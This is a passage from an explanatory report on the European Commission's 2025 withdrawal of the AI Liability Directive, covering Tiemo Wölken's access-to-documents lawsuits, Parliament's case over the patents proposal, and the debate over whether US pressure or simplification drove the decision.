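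Voss gave a different reason for continuing, which was the cost to companies of dealing with 27 sets of national liability rules. But he told the January meeting that he would consider dropping the directive if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states. In a consultation that Euronews reported the following month, he gave non-material harm as an example of how national rules differed.

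The proposed directive would have changed little in that example. It left each country to decide which harms to compensate, how to define fault and whether to keep rules more generous to claimants. A company selling recruitment software across the EU would therefore still have faced 27 regimes, though with some common rules on evidence. Voss's argument better supported a more ambitious law, such as the regulation the research service had recommended.

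## Why did Wölken sue the Commission after the directive was dropped?

Wölken sued to obtain the Commission's documents on its decision to withdraw the AI Liability Directive and a proposal on patents. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw both. Wölken requested the documents, and in July, still without them, he said he was going to court. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, quotes him as saying that his requests had given the Commission an opportunity "to clear up such rumours". He was referring to rumours that it had dropped the proposals after its president, Ursula von der Leyen, met US Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris.

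Wölken's lawsuit concerns what the Commission must disclose. The court will not decide in this case whether the Commission was entitled to withdraw the directive, and the lawsuit cannot revive it.

### From the announcement to the formal withdrawal

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February. In an annex, it listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw, giving the reason "no foreseeable agreement". It added that it would consider making another proposal or choosing a different approach, as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports. According to LexisNexis, Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner responsible for relations with Parliament and the national governments, said that some proposals had been stuck for years and that there were "serious doubts" about their progress in 2025.

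The proposal on standard-essential patents was on the same list. These patents protect technology that a product must use to meet a technical standard, so a carmaker or a maker of payment terminals cannot simply design around them. Parliament had adopted its position on that proposal in February 2024, but it never voted on the liability directive.

Parliament and the governments had six months to object. In April the Legal Affairs Committee questioned Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, at length about the directive. Agence Europe headlined its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*. On 31 July a spokesperson told Kroet that the Commission had considered the objections and confirmed the withdrawal. The notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

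### Wölken's cases at the General Court

Wölken announced his lawsuit on 22 July, nine days before the Commission confirmed the withdrawal. According to MLex's *EU lawmaker sues European Commission over AI liability, patents bills withdrawal* (2025), he said he was suing over a lack of transparency, to "bring clarity" and obtain the documents. Kroet writes that the Commission had not answered his requests, while Wölken himself complained that it had decided to "delay" them.

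The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026) lists 18 cases over access to documents filed against the Commission in 2025 in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Wölken brought three of them (T-483/25, T-662/25 and T-784/25). The list does not include their subjects.

T-662/25, filed on 26 September 2025, is the patents case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation on standard essential patents*. The court numbers cases in the order they arrive, so T-483/25 was filed earlier and is probably the action Wölken announced in July. Since he said he was suing over both proposals, at least one of the other two cases presumably concerns the liability directive. The court decided none of the three in 2025, and no ruling was publicly known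 by early December 2026.

Digital Policy Alert's record of the patents case mostly describes a dispute over documents, but it ends by wrongly describing Wölken's lawsuit as an attempt to annul the withdrawal itself. It also lists Parliament's November 2025 vote to maintain the lawsuit, but that vote concerned a different case, which Parliament had brought in its own name.

Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had filed that case on 14 November to meet a deadline, MLex reports. Members backed it eleven days later by 334 votes to 294, with 11 abstentions. René Repasi, another German Social Democrat, recommended suing, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on European Parliament President to refer withdrawal of regulation*. The roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Decision to maintain the action before the Court of Justice* shows that most of the European People's Party, to which von der Leyen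 belongs, voted against.

Parliament argues that the Commission's withdrawal of the SEP proposal was unlawful. It relies on a 2015 judgment that, according to Marks & Clerk's *The European Parliament takes on the Commission over SEP reform*, allows the Commission to withdraw a proposal only if it has "cogent evidence" that a court can review. Parliament says the Commission had no such evidence and failed in its duty to cooperate with the other institutions. ip fray expects no decision before 2027 (*CJEU publishes European Parliament's suit against European Commission's decision to withdraw SEP*, 2026).

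The case covers only the patents proposal. Parliament had a stronger grievance there because the Commission withdrew the proposal after members had negotiated and adopted a position on it. Parliament had no position on AI liability, and its committees were still arguing about whether they wanted the law.

### When the Commission may keep a document secret

Regulation 1049/2001 gives every EU citizen and resident a right to see documents held by the Commission, Parliament and the Council. Applicants need not give a reason, and under this regulation a member of Parliament has the same right as anyone else. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and it has another 15 working days to answer. It can extend either period in exceptional cases. If it still has not replied when the second period ends, its silence counts as a refusal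 and the applicant can go to court.

The Commission often misses these limits. On the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025), an experienced applicant complained that requests for important information tend to fall into a "black hole" for months or even years, while the applicant's deadline for an appeal stays fixed. So Wölken's complaint about delay is common and does not by itself suggest that the Commission was hiding anything about Vance. The campaign group Access Info Europe has brought a separate case, over documents on food labelling, to establish the legal consequences of a missed deadline.

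The Commission may refuse access to a document only under the exceptions listed in Article 4 of the regulation. One of these protects its decision-making. While a decision is pending, the Commission may withhold an internal document if disclosure would seriously undermine the process. Once it has decided, it may withhold only opinions written for its internal deliberations, and only if disclosure would do serious harm. In both cases, it must release the document if an overriding public interest requires it.

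In the patents case, Wölken first argues that the Commission relied on this exception for an ongoing decision even though it had already withdrawn the proposal. The strength of this argument depends on when the Commission refused his request. Applicants generally have two months and ten days to challenge an EU decision, so a case filed on 26 September must concern a refusal from mid-July or later. If the Commission refused in August, it had already confirmed the withdrawal and could hardly say that it was still deciding. If it refused in mid-July, it could reply that Parliament and the governments still had a few days to object. But that reply would also help Wölken, because the public interest in knowing the reasons was greatest while someone could still act on them.

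He also argues that the Commission failed to identify and keep all the relevant documents. A General Court ruling from May 2025, *New York Times vs European Commission*, helps his argument. A journalist and her newspaper had asked for text messages between von der Leyen and the chief executive of Pfizer, and the Commission had replied that it did not have them. Courts presume that such a statement is true, but applicants can rebut the presumption with evidence that the documents existed. The Commission must then plausibly explain why it cannot find them. It had not done so, and the court annulled its refusal.

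The right of access covers only documents that exist. If the Commission tells Wölken that it has no record of what von der Leyen and Vance said about AI rules, he would need some evidence that one exists, perhaps an email in which an official promises to circulate notes. If nobody took notes, he could win on the law without finding out what they said.

A surviving note might be harder to obtain than the Commission's other papers, because another exception protects international relations. The Commission must refuse any disclosure that would harm them, however strong the public interest. Drafts of the work programme are more likely to be released, since they fall mainly under the exception for decision-making.

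If Wölken wins, the court will annul the refusal and the Commission will have to decide on his request again. The Commission could then release the documents or find a better reason to withhold them. If it released them before the judgment, the court would normally close the case. Five of the access cases against the Commission ended in 2025 because the General Court found that it no longer needed to rule.

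### Did American pressure end the directive?

The argument that American pressure led the Commission to drop the directive rests on timing. Vance attacked European regulation of technology at the Paris summit on 11 February, and the Commission adopted its work programme the same day. Datta and Hartmann (2025) linked the two events within hours in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. Wölken's statement also placed the withdrawal after the meeting. He called the claims he wanted the Commission to address "rumours", and nothing published since has substantiated them.

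The directive was in trouble long before Vance spoke. More than two years after the Commission proposed it, the Council had held only preliminary discussions in a working party on civil law. Sasdelli describes governments and diplomats as generally indifferent to the proposal. Some doubted that the EU needed it once the revised Product Liability Directive covered software. In a December 2024 entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024), Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, demanded that the German government use its influence in the Council to stop the negotiations. In January, two weeks before the summit, conservatives and liberals in the European Parliament were attacking the proposal.

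But the Commission's explanation has weaknesses too. It predicted "no foreseeable agreement" when negotiations had hardly begun, partly because everyone had waited for the AI Act. The Commission had sent out an updated text as recently as July 2024, which would have been odd if it considered the proposal hopeless. According to the European Parliament, Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue working on the proposal. The Internal Market Committee called for rejection only in May 2025, so its opinion cannot explain the withdrawal announcement in February, though it may have made the withdrawal easier to confirm in July.

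The Commission also had a motive that didn't depend on American pressure. It was pursuing a programme of simplification, and ip fray reports that Virkkunen defended dropping the patents proposal by saying that Europe "needs less bureaucracy". Few governments were ready to defend the directive, so it would have been an easy choice for a Commission looking for laws to cut. On the available evidence, this explanation is likelier than American pressure. The summit may have affected the timing or removed any remaining hesitation, but nobody has shown that it did.

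Dated drafts of the annex could answer much of this question. If the directive was already on the list in mid-January, the Paris meeting was not the reason. If it first appeared on 10 or 11 February, the Commission would need to explain the timing. An early date would not rule out American lobbying before the summit, though, so Wölken would also need the Commission's correspondence with US officials and companies. His requests were therefore reasonable even though the evidence for the rumour was weak.

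### Did the withdrawal make things simpler for companies?

According to Kroet, Virkkunen's more specific objection was that countries would have "applied the rules in different ways". She had a point, since the directive left fault and compensable harm to national law. But without the directive, countries also differ in how a claimant gets evidence and who has to prove causation. Her objection is a better argument for a regulation than for having no EU law on the subject.

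The complaint about bureaucracy was largely misplaced, because the directive would have required no licences or regular reports, and a company would normally have encountered it only when somebody claimed compensation. Businesses would have faced higher insurance premiums, more careful record-keeping and more successful claims. The industry federation had reason to care about these costs, but they would have come from paying for harm rather than from filling in forms.

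Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the withdrawal will hurt the companies it was supposed to help, because without common liability rules they must deal with 27 national regimes. He says this burden falls disproportionately on European businesses.

For example, a small Spanish company might sell recruitment software in Germany and Poland. If a rejected applicant threatens to sue, the company needs a lawyer in her country to tell it whether a court can demand its logs before the lawsuit starts and whether she must prove that a flaw in the training data lowered her score. The directive would have made the answers broadly similar across the EU. A large American competitor faces the same legal differences but already employs lawyers in most EU countries.

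However, the Spanish company would still have needed local advice on fault and damages, so the directive would have saved it only part of the expense. The withdrawal also did not make existing law more complex, because the directive had never come into force. Nannini's argument is sound as a comparison with what Europe might have had, but it would be stronger if the abandoned law had harmonised more.

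Andrea Bertolini, an Italian legal scholar, wrote the July 2025 study for Parliament that recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. If adopted as a regulation, strict liability would answer Virkkunen's objection better than the directive could have, because national courts would no longer apply their own standards of negligence to these systems.

Bertolini's proposal would also cost companies more. The Spanish company would have to pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and would probably need insurance before selling anything. A government indifferent to the mild version is unlikely to welcome that. The proposal may be the better law, but lack of support in the Council, the Commission's stated reason for dropping the directive, would be an even bigger obstacle to it.

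### Calls for a new law

In July 2025 the Commission's spokesperson said it would draw lessons from the failed negotiations and keep listening to interested parties, which committed it to nothing. Brando Benifei and Axel Voss's joint request to bring the directive back has some political weight, because they come from Parliament's two largest groups and had worked on the file. But they asked for the Commission's text rather than the strict liability that their committee's own study recommended.

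Wölken's known public comments on AI since then have been about other subjects. In early 2026, during the debate on a parliamentary report about copyright, he warned against abolishing the EU rule that permits text and data mining. heise online's *AI and Copyright* quotes him as saying that this would leave AI models in Europe in "a very deep legal uncertainty", by which he meant uncertainty for the companies that train models and the people whose work they use. Since the withdrawal, he is not known to have said what liability rules should replace the directive, even in his statement about the lawsuit.
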